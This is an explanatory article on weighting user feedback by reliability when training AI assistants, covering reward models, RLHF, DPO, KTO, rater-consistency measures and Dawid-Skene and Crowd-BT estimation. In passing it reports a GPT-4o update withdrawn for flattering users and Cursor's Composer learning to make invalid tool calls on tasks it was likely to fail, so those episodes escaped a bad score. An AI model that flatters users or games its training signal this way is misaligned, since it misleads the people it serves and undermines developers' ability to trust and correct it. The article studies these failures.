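# Weighting user feedback by reliability when training AI assistants

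## How user feedback becomes training data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI is a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on people's judgements of its answers. Some judgements come from raters, whom the developer pays to judge answers under written instructions. Others come from the product's users. User feedback is any signal from these users, such as a thumb up or down, an emoji, a choice between two answers, or what they do next. Weighting it by reliability means letting some of it count for more in training, on the grounds that some people's feedback is a better guide to what the developer wants.

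The idea of learning from users predates ChatGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated throughout a conversation whether its partner was satisfied. When the estimate fell too low, it asked what it should have said instead. The researchers retrained it on 60,000 answers to that question and 60,000 replies from satisfied partners. Its accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 rose from 30.3% to 39.7% when it was first trained on 20,000 human examples, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it was first trained on 131,000. The users were crowdworkers instructed to chat, so the experiment didn't test feedback from people with no particular reason to be careful.

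### What users give

Explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, is rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that Meta AI users put a "Love" heart on roughly 0.1% of messages. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. They say users rarely click because it doesn't help them finish what they came to do.

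Few users rate responses with a thumbs up or down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on such ratings from Claude users, describes those who give them as a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from ordinary traffic. In its October 2024 sample, 75.7% of the ratings were thumbs up.

Implicit feedback is far more common. In the same 40,000 Chinese sessions, users repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. At Google, a language model classified the tone of developers' follow-up messages and detected approval or annoyance in about 8% of turns, with annoyance seven times as common as approval. These mostly negative replies contrast with the heavily positive thumbs ratings at the other company, and the feedback channel may explain the difference as much as product quality does.

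This extra signal is ambiguous. A person who repeats a question may have disliked the answer or may want a second version. When Nam and colleagues checked 150 turns by hand, the automatic reading of tone matched the human one in 75% of them. *WildReward* (2026) sorted users' follow-up messages by satisfaction into about 186,000 training examples. That project ran into a different problem, which is that people often react badly when an assistant correctly refuses a dangerous request.

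Paid rating avoids most of these problems because the company controls the conditions. It picks the prompts, and it can include test questions with known answers, show a rater the same item twice, or compare several raters' judgments of the same item. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, explain that these checks don't carry over to users because the platform can't control what people ask or require anyone to judge again, and expert review of every unique prompt would be impractical. Usually only one person judges an answer, and only once. However, that person knows what the question was for, which a paid rater doesn't.

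Users also judge responses by their own needs, which other users may not share. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is fair, but it doesn't justify making every future pasta recipe vegan. The researchers had a language model classify critical replies from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% held for everyone who might ask the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 86.1% of them.

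Researchers disagree about how much such replies help improve a model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues partly blame how people measure the benefit. They planted errors in good answers and asked a small model to revise them. The model fixed 77.9% of the errors when given a simulated user's correction and 42.7% without one. When only the feedback version of a larger model's revision fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that version just 54.6% of the time. They report the same pattern in real conversations, but the planted errors are better evidence because the automatic check of what counted as fixed in those conversations agreed only weakly with a human's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full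 agreement).

### From judgements to a score

The standard raw material for training is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one of which somebody marked as better. ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two answers and asks for a choice, produces pairs directly. To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer to a prompt x a hidden score r, and it assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

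P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

A reward model is a model that learns these scores. Typically it is a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number in place of words. Training adjusts it so that chosen answers score above rejected ones, by making this sum over all pairs as small as possible:

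L = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the scores to use. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this tends to find the reward model's mistakes and exploit them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training maximises

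average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where y is an answer, π is the assistant in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, KL measures how far apart the two are in the answers they tend to give, and τ sets the price of drifting.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, and solving it for the reward shows that r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where β is the same as τ, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when two answers in a pair are compared, so a developer can replace r in the loss L with the scaled log-ratio and train the assistant directly on the pairs.

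A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so neither recipe can use it directly. One alternative is to train a reward model to predict the click. Han and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart, using a million answers labeled 1 if they had a heart and 0 if they didn't. An answer that drew no reaction therefore counted as a negative example. Because hearts are rare, the team also oversampled them until they made up 10% of the data. By simple arithmetic, this made an answer with a heart about 110 times as likely to enter the training set as one without.

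The other way out is a loss for single labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed one and named it Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who studied how people perceive gains and losses. Write s for the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and z₀ for a baseline, the assistant's average drift from its starting point. Each answer then adds to the loss:

λ_D · (1 − σ(β(s − z₀))) if the user liked it

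λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))) if the user disliked it

Training pushes liked answers above the baseline and disliked ones below it. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single labels, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, which suggests that a product that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings isn't at a great disadvantage.

### Where a weight can enter

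The most direct place is the single example. Put a factor wᵢ in front of each term of the reward model's loss:

L = −Σ wᵢ log σ(r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ))

Suppose four users compare answers A and B, and three choose A. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. If the developer doubts the fourth user and gives that vote a weight of 0.25, the figure rises to 3/3.25, or 92%. If the question is medical and the fourth user is a doctor, a weight of 3 gives each answer a 50% chance, and any higher weight makes the model favor B. Real users almost never cast four votes on one pair, so the model averages votes across similar prompts and answers.

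Examples with equal weights can still have unequal influence on training. Each example pushes the score gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, with a strength of wᵢ times σ(−gap). With a weight of 1, the push is 0.05 if the model already scores the chosen answer 3 points higher, and 0.95 if it scores that answer 3 points lower. A careless click for the worse answer in an easy case, where the model already scores the better answer much higher, therefore has nearly the most influence a click of that weight can have.

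*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) singles out reward models as a good place to weight individual examples, because preference data are noisy and come from many sources, including AI judges. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) points out that ordinary DPO treats every comparison as correct, which is equivalent to giving each a weight of 1. The paper puts its own weights inside the probability, where a weight of ½ makes a comparison uninformative and a weight of 0 reverses it. In the formula above, the weight multiplies the logarithm, so a weight of 0 removes the example.

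Discarding examples also affects what a model learns. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, used to discard examples in which its model Composer had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

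A developer can also weight by user, giving all of a person's examples the same wᵢ. A weight of zero drops the person. Cai and Li estimate how attentive each user is and give zero weight to those below a cut-off. If the developer sets no user weights, users are still weighted by how many ratings they give, since someone with 200 ratings enters the sum 200 times.

Finally, a weight can apply to a whole signal. Companies rarely train on user feedback alone, so they have to decide how much the users' reward model counts relative to the others. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness, as judged by paid raters, a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and then tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues made paid raters' preferences the main reward and kept user signals in a supporting role, because user signals stayed noisy even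 after extensive filtering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting" shapes how the model behaves. The company had just withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which it had trained with an added signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

KTO has two weights of this sort, λ_D for all the likes and λ_U for all the dislikes. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing them so that the likes together carry between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the dislikes. If 75.7% of a product's ratings are thumbs-up, as in the Claude sample, each thumbs-down would then count two to three times as much as each thumbs-up.

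### One thumbs-down, from click to model

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together, gets five paragraphs with the answer in the last one, and clicks thumbs-down. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation, not just the rated answer. OpenAI also links the feedback to the whole conversation, even for people who have opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

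Next the developer decides what to keep. Nie and colleagues describe a typical sequence at Meta, where the developer removes whatever fails the privacy and safety filters, thins out near-duplicates, and then rebalances the data, for instance so that no single chatbot character supplies more than 3% of the conversations. Each step changes the odds that a given thumbs-up or thumbs-down stays in the data, so each acts as a weight.

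If the medicine question is kept, it becomes one row of data: the conversation, the answer, and a label for "disliked". The row doesn't record why. The user may have objected to the length, to the order, or to being told no. A reward model trains on this row and many others, and if enough of the disliked answers are long and put the point at the end, it learns to score such answers lower. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers to many prompts, the reward models score them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The company then tests the new version, often tries it on a small share of users, and releases it. At Cursor, which relies mostly on implicit signals such as whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, the whole process takes about five hours.

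The changed model then answers everyone, including people who would have liked the five paragraphs. Nobody had to check whether the person who clicked had read to the end, knew anything about medicines, or was in a bad mood. A developer who leaves every weight at 1 has chosen to ignore these differences, and that choice needs justification as much as any other weighting does.

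## What it means for a user's feedback to be reliable

Before giving some users more weight, a developer has to decide what their feedback should be a guide to. A person's reliability is how closely their feedback tracks a stated target. For choices between two answers, it is a probability:

R(u, T) = P(user u picks the answer that ranks higher on target T)

A user who chooses between answers by tossing a coin has a reliability of 0.5, and one who always picks the better answer by the standard of T has a reliability of 1. A user with a reliability of 0 would be just as useful, since the developer could reverse every vote. Reliability also depends on which prompts the user judges. A programmer might score 0.95 on questions about code and 0.5 on questions about tax.

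Standard reward modeling doesn't specify T. Liu and colleagues describe it as inferring one hidden reward function from feedback that is noisy, subjective and varies from person to person. If each answer has only one true score, any vote against the higher-scoring answer counts as noise, whether the person misread the answer or just prefers short ones. In practice, T then defaults to the average view of whichever users gave feedback.

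### Four targets

Feedback could reflect whether an answer is factually correct, satisfies the user now, serves the user's longer-term interest, or is what users in general would prefer. These criteria often agree, but not always.

Users can be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance, with answers written in advance. Some answers were true and some false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. On a five-point scale, people were about 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, and about 1.9 points more satisfied with an answer of either kind than with a refusal. Satisfaction is therefore some guide to which of two answers is correct, but a bad guide to whether a wrong answer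 is better than an admission that the assistant can't answer, and a model trained on it would learn to guess. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had no stake in the answers, so people with a real problem might mind false answers more.

*Who's in Charge?* compares users' satisfaction with something closer to their long-term interests. The researchers had a language model flag Claude conversations that users had rated and that could lead a person to form false beliefs, hand a moral judgment over to the AI, or let it script a personal decision. Flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when people had acted on such advice and often regretted it, for instance after sending a message the AI had drafted, but above average when they had come to believe something false. People who never find out that an assistant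 misled them have no reason to complain. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

One user's satisfaction can also differ from everyone else's, as with the vegan pasta recipe.

### Five reasons why feedback misses a target

An inattentive user chooses without regard to the answers, so their votes split evenly and their errors are as common on easy questions as on hard ones. Cai and Li define inattention as closeness to a fair coin toss. If a quarter of all clicks are random, an answer that 90% of careful users prefer gets 80% of the votes, so it still wins but by a smaller margin. Some careless users instead follow a pattern, such as always clicking the answer on the left, which a developer can detect by shuffling the order of the answers. Inattention justifies a lower weight under every target.

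A user who lacks skill can read carefully and still not know which answer is right. These errors cluster on hard questions and unfamiliar topics, so the weight given to feedback should vary by topic as well as by person. If the training target is the user's own satisfaction, the user needs no skill to judge it, so lack of skill is no reason to reduce the weight.

Systematic bias pushes a user's errors in one direction. The user's choices become predictable from something irrelevant to what the feedback is meant to measure, such as a response's length or confident tone. Giving that user's feedback less weight helps only if other users don't share the bias. If they do, the developer has to estimate how much length or tone sways people and subtract that effect.

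A difference in taste can look the same as bias in the data. Someone who keeps choosing short answers is biased if the target is correctness, but is stating a preference if the target is their own satisfaction. Questions with known answers help separate the two, because a person who merely likes brevity will still reject a short answer that is wrong. Taste doesn't justify giving someone a lower weight. If the target is what all users prefer, each person should count equally, which means reducing the weight of people who rate a lot rather than people who disagree.

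Bad intent is hard to detect in one person's voting record. Someone who wants to change what the model tells other people may read closely, know which answer is better, and vote honestly on every topic but one. Signs are more likely to appear across accounts, such as when many new accounts vote the same way on the same subject. A developer who finds such votes should give them zero weight.

### Four hard cases

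The same click can be reliable for one target and unreliable for another:

| Feedback | Correctness | Satisfaction now | Longer-term interest | What all users prefer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A novice upvotes a confident wrong medical answer | Unreliable | Reliable | Unreliable | Reliable if most people would believe it too |
| An expert downvotes a simple explanation that suits beginners | Unreliable, unless the simplification is false | Reliable | Usually reliable | Unreliable if most people who ask are beginners |
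| A user downvotes a proper refusal | Doesn't apply | Reliable | Depends on the request | Probably reliable |
| A joker clicks at random | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

A novice in medicine lacks the skill to judge whether a medical answer is correct. A good record of rating recipes or travel plans would make this problem worse if each user had a single weight, because the novice's medical ratings would then count for more. The novice's thumbs-up may still be accurate about clarity or tone, but it doesn't show whether the rating reflects those qualities or the facts.

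An expert is probably better than most users at spotting errors, so a developer who measures reliability by accuracy will give the expert's feedback more weight. This will make the assistant worse for beginners, who need simpler answers than the expert prefers. The conflict is partly reduced because a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. If experts phrase their questions differently from other users, the model can learn to score technical answers higher for experts and simple answers higher for everyone else. It can't do this when experts and beginners type the same prompt.

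Users who click at random as a joke are easy to handle, because their clicks are identical in the data to random clicks from bored users and do the same harm. The developer can give both groups the same low weight without knowing why they clicked.

A downvoted refusal is the hardest case. People's views of refusals seem to have little to do with whether the refusal was justified. In a user study reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for standard responses.

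Implicit feedback has the same problem. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this randomness to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. In 7 of the 13 sets of conversations with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to do so. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one the estimate was that refusals made another message more likely, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. A developer who treats continued conversation as approval would wrongly count those retries as approval.

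*WildReward* treats users' complaints about proper refusals as labeling errors. The team used a language model to find 572 of these complaints, about 0.3% of the training data, and corrected their labels. With the corrections, the smaller reward model scored the refusal higher for 90.4% of the dangerous requests in a standard test, compared with 28.5% without them. But the corrections made the model worse on harmless requests, where it scored the helpful answer higher 72.0% of the time, compared with 97.0% without them.

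It is misleading to call these complaints errors, because the users accurately reported that they were dissatisfied. A refusal is often proper because of the interests of someone outside the conversation, which none of the four targets covers. A developer who cares about outsiders has to add their interests as a separate target and get the labels from someone other than the user, because reweighting users can't recover information that hardly any of them provide.

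### Are users the best judges of their own prompts?

Cai and Li call users "the best experts" on answers to their own prompts. Their argument is that prompts now cover so many subjects that paid raters may not know the topic, while the person asking often does. To justify training a shared assistant on users' clicks, the argument needs five premises:

1. The user knows what the answer is for.
2. The user can tell whether the answer is good.
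3. The click reports that judgment.
4. The user would still agree with it later.
5. An answer that suits this user suits other people who ask the same thing.

The strongest reason to trust a user's feedback is that the user knows the purpose of the request. Only the user knows whether an email is for a friend or a boss, or which reading of an ambiguous question they meant. Even so, their feedback can be unreliable when they ask the wrong question, such as how to fix a setting that isn't causing the problem.

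How well users can judge an answer depends on why they asked. A lawyer who wants a contract summarized can check the summary, and a programmer can run the code. Many other people ask because they don't know the answer. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated true answers only about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones on a five-point scale. The average rating across both was 3.5, so false answers averaged roughly 3.1, which is above the middle of the scale.

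Users' clicks only weakly reflect their judgment because, as Cai and Li themselves stress, nobody rewards users for choosing carefully. The regretted messages to partners and relatives are evidence against the premise that users would still agree with their feedback later. The results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that what suits one user often doesn't suit others.

The argument still supports giving users the main say on whether an answer was relevant, had the right tone and format, and got the job done. It gives no reason to trust them over an expert on facts, or over anyone else on harm to third parties.

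### Feedback with no preference behind it

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a person giving feedback sometimes has no view to report. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

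The paper sorts ratings into four types. Non-attitudes carry no information about what the person values, and the researchers would drop them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, carry some information. Measurement artifacts come from people misunderstanding the task or not reading the answer. Genuine preferences are worth training on, even if some are still unsettled.

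Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, the typical rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

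These rates overstate the problem. The similarity measure compares prompts, and people may score two answers to the same prompt differently because one answer is better. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs in the main analysis, only 65 had both identical prompts and identical answers. The paper also gives two overall rates for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 19.9% in the main text and 54.9% in an appendix, and doesn't reconcile them. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differ in ways that ought to change the rating. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. In about 106 of the 240 cases that count as inconsistent, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered worse.

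The narrower tests are more convincing. In 44 PRISM cases, a person scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes (no real preference), 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. The 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to ratings in general, because the sample included only inconsistent cases. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems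 at 100 and the reworded version at 0.

The paper's largest claims rest on another measure, which it calculates for each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally many of their ratings picked at random)

A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, so removing the inconsistent half raises the average harm rating as well as making the data more consistent. According to the abstract, filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation of five-rater panels, the verdict flips on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only consistent raters vote and on 11 when only inconsistent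 raters do. These add up to 18.7%, so the abstract's figure appears to combine two separate comparisons.

A deeper problem with the ratio is that it partly rewards people for judging prompts by topic. Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts at 11 levels, from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about children will have a low ratio on that theme, while someone who does the job better, giving 5 to the harmless prompts and 95 to the dangerous ones, will have a high ratio.

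The ratio is also a poor guide to who is reliable. In the paper's statistical model for PluriHarms, traits such as age, education and politics explain almost none of the variance in the ratio. Differences between people account for about 11% of the remaining variance, and differences between themes account for about half. One weight per user would therefore capture very little of this inconsistency. The researchers leave open whether weighting feedback by their measures would improve a reward model.

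Non-attitudes, or ratings from people who have no real opinion, are probably rarer in voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback than in paid ratings, since users with no opinion about a response can ignore the buttons. ChatGPT's comparison mode is closer to paid rating because users are shown two responses and prompted to make a choice they hadn't planned to make.

### Why consistency doesn't show that someone is right

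Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score. The score would combine four measures of consistency: whether people answer the same way at different times, when the wording changes, when the order changes, and across related questions.

Suppose a person picks answer A with probability p each time they see a certain pair. If they see it twice, the chance that they choose the same answer both times is

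p² + (1 − p)²

If a user's choices are independent, someone who picks answer A with probability 0.9 will make the same choice twice 82% of the time, and so will someone who picks it with probability 0.1. If A is the correct answer, a repeat test therefore gives the same score to someone who is right nine times out of ten and someone who is wrong nine times out of ten. Consistent choices are evidence of a stable view or habit, but that habit could be a preference for long answers. People with a systematic bias, an unusual taste, a firm misconception or a plan to manipulate the model can all pass the test.

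The researchers acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of two raters who judge whether a response is "helpful", where one may take the word to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent while measuring different things. A thumbs-up button comes with no definition, so users' interpretations of it can differ even more.

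Consistency isn't even strictly necessary for feedback to be useful. Someone who is right 60% of the time makes the same choice on a repeated item 52% of the time, and the 15 to 20 repeated items that the paper recommends are too few to distinguish that from chance. But a majority of 101 such people would pick the right answer about 98% of the time if their errors are independent. Low consistency is therefore a reason to give a person's feedback less weight, but not necessarily to ignore it.

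To find out whether a user is right, the developer needs evidence from outside the feedback, such as an expert's verdict, a program that runs, or a verified fact.

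## Estimating reliability when several people judge the same answers

Other people's judgments of the same answers can supply some of that evidence. Suppose three people compare many pairs of answers, one answer in each pair is truly better, and the three pick it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If their errors are independent, the first person agrees with each of the others on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. A developer who sees only these agreement rates can work backwards. Let p be a person's accuracy and e = 2p − 1 their edge over a coin toss. Doubling two people's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their edges, which here is 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The first person's edge therefore satisfies

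e₁² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

so e₁ is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.9. Nobody had to look up a right answer.

Minus 0.8 also solves the equation, because people with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would agree just as often, so the developer has to assume that most people do better than chance. The calculation also needs many shared pairs, because it depends on telling an agreement rate of 52% from one of 50%. The standard error of an agreement rate over n pairs is about 0.5/√n, so the difference reaches two standard errors only at about 2,500 pairs.

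### The Dawid-Skene model

Latent-annotator models extend this idea to any number of people and labels. They infer the correct labels and each person's error rate together. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene developed the best-known model in 1979 to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says it has been a workhorse of crowdsourcing ever since.

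The model gives each item i a hidden true label, and π(t) is the share of items whose true label is t. Each person j has a confusion matrix Cⱼ, a table whose entry Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that the person chooses label k when the true label is t. When people compare two answers, the labels could be "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". Someone who avoids taking sides has high values in the "tie" column, and a perfect judge has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists the model's assumptions: each person behaves the same way throughout, an item affects their choice only through its true label, and different people's errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

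If the developer knew the true labels, estimating the matrices would be a matter of counting. If the developer knew the matrices, Bayes' rule would give the labels. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two. The expectation step, or E-step, holds the matrices fixed and computes the probability γᵢ(t) that item i has true label t:

γᵢ(t) = π(t) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ) / Σₛ [π(s) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(s, yᵢⱼ)]

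where yᵢⱼ is person j's answer on item i, and the products run over everyone who judged that item. The maximization step, or M-step, holds these probabilities fixed and recounts:

Cⱼ(t, k) = (sum of γᵢ(t) over items that j labeled k) / (sum of γᵢ(t) over all items that j labeled)

π(t) = average of γᵢ(t) over all items

An item with a 70% chance of being "A is better" therefore counts as 0.7 of such an item. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much. Each round makes the observed votes more probable under the model, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

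Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge ten pairs, with no ties. They all agree on six, Cleo disagrees with the other two on three, and Ben disagrees with the other two on one. For simplicity, each person has a single accuracy, starting at 0.7, instead of a full matrix. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the one-coin model. The first E-step estimates that the majority's answer is 93% likely to be right on unanimous pairs and 70% likely on split ones. The M-step then estimates accuracies of 0.84 for Ana, 0.80 for Ben and 0.72 for Cleo. In the second round, the majority's answer is 89% likely to be right where Cleo disagrees but only 77% likely where Ben does, because Ben's estimated accuracy is now higher than Cleo's. The accuracies move to 0.93, 0.88 and 0.70, and eventually settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.7.

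Ana's estimated error rate is zero only because she was never in the minority on ten pairs. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) identifies this tendency to overfit as a drawback of the Dawid-Skene model and proposes variants that try to overcome it. Estimating a full confusion matrix makes the overfitting worse, since three possible labels mean six free parameters per person. A developer can limit it by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average until that person has judged many items.

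### How much one good voter should count

With two equally likely options and one accuracy per person, the E-step reduces to a weighted vote. If A is better, the probability of the votes is p multiplied over everyone who chose A, times 1 − p multiplied over everyone who chose B. If B is better, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

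ln(P(A is better) / P(B is better)) = Σ over A's voters of ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) − Σ over B's voters of ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ))

Each vote should therefore count in proportion to ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that the voter is right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982, and *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) derives a weighted vote in the same way from the general Dawid-Skene model. An accuracy of 0.5 gives a weight of 0, 0.6 gives 0.41, 0.9 gives 2.20 and 0.99 gives 4.60. An accuracy of 0.1 gives −2.20, so that person's vote counts against the answer they chose.

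In the earlier example, three people have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If the first disagrees with the other two, the first person's weight is 2.20 and the others' combined weight is 0.81. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the first person is right with probability 0.8. It would take six people with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote one with an accuracy of 0.9.

A simple majority of these three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than asking the first person alone. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, the same as the first person, because the other two can't change the verdict. Their votes should still change the developer's confidence in it, to 95% if both agree with the first person and 80% if both disagree. If they split, it stays at 90%. Weights in direct proportion to accuracy would wrongly let the other two outvote the first person, since 0.6 + 0.6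 is more than 0.9.

A developer can use that probability directly in training by giving "A is better" a weight of 0.8 and "B is better" a weight of 0.2 in the reward model's loss. The loss is then lowest when A scores about 1.39 points more than B, which is the natural log of 0.8/0.2.

The formula assumes that the developer knows each person's accuracy. When an accuracy is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can change the person's weight a lot. Ana's estimated accuracy of 1 would give her an infinite weight.

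### Models for choices between two answers

The Dawid-Skene model treats every pair of answers as a separate question and every question as equally hard. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for difficulty through the gap between the two answers' scores, and researchers have added rater reliability to it in two main ways.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, gives each person k a probability ηₖ of reporting their choice the right way round:

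P(k picks A) = ηₖ · σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − ηₖ) · σ(r_B − r_A)

The alternative gives each person a sensitivity βₖ to the gap:

P(k picks A) = σ(βₖ · (r_A − r_B))

A person who clicks at random has an η of 0.5 or a β of 0. Someone who reliably picks the worse answer has an η below 0.5 or a negative β. The two models differ in where they expect mistakes:

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Sensitivity, β = 0.5 |
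| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

(Each figure is the chance that the person picks the higher-scoring answer.)

Under Crowd-BT, a person keeps making mistakes however obvious the better answer is, which suits inattention, while under the sensitivity model, mistakes cluster on close calls, which suits a lack of skill. The choice of model also affects how much influence a surprising vote has. A vote against a 3-point gap has a push of 0.95 in plain Bradley-Terry training, but only 0.41 under the sensitivity model with β at 0.5. Under Crowd-BT with η at 0.8, the push is 0.12, because most such votes would be errors. Crowd-BT thus removes most of the excess influence of careless clicks in easy cases, but it also reduces the influence of a careful vote that exposes a real mistake in the reward model by the same amount.

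Neither model allows for a person who judges answers well in one subject and badly in another. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues make this objection to a fixed β and cite work that lets β vary with the type of prompt.

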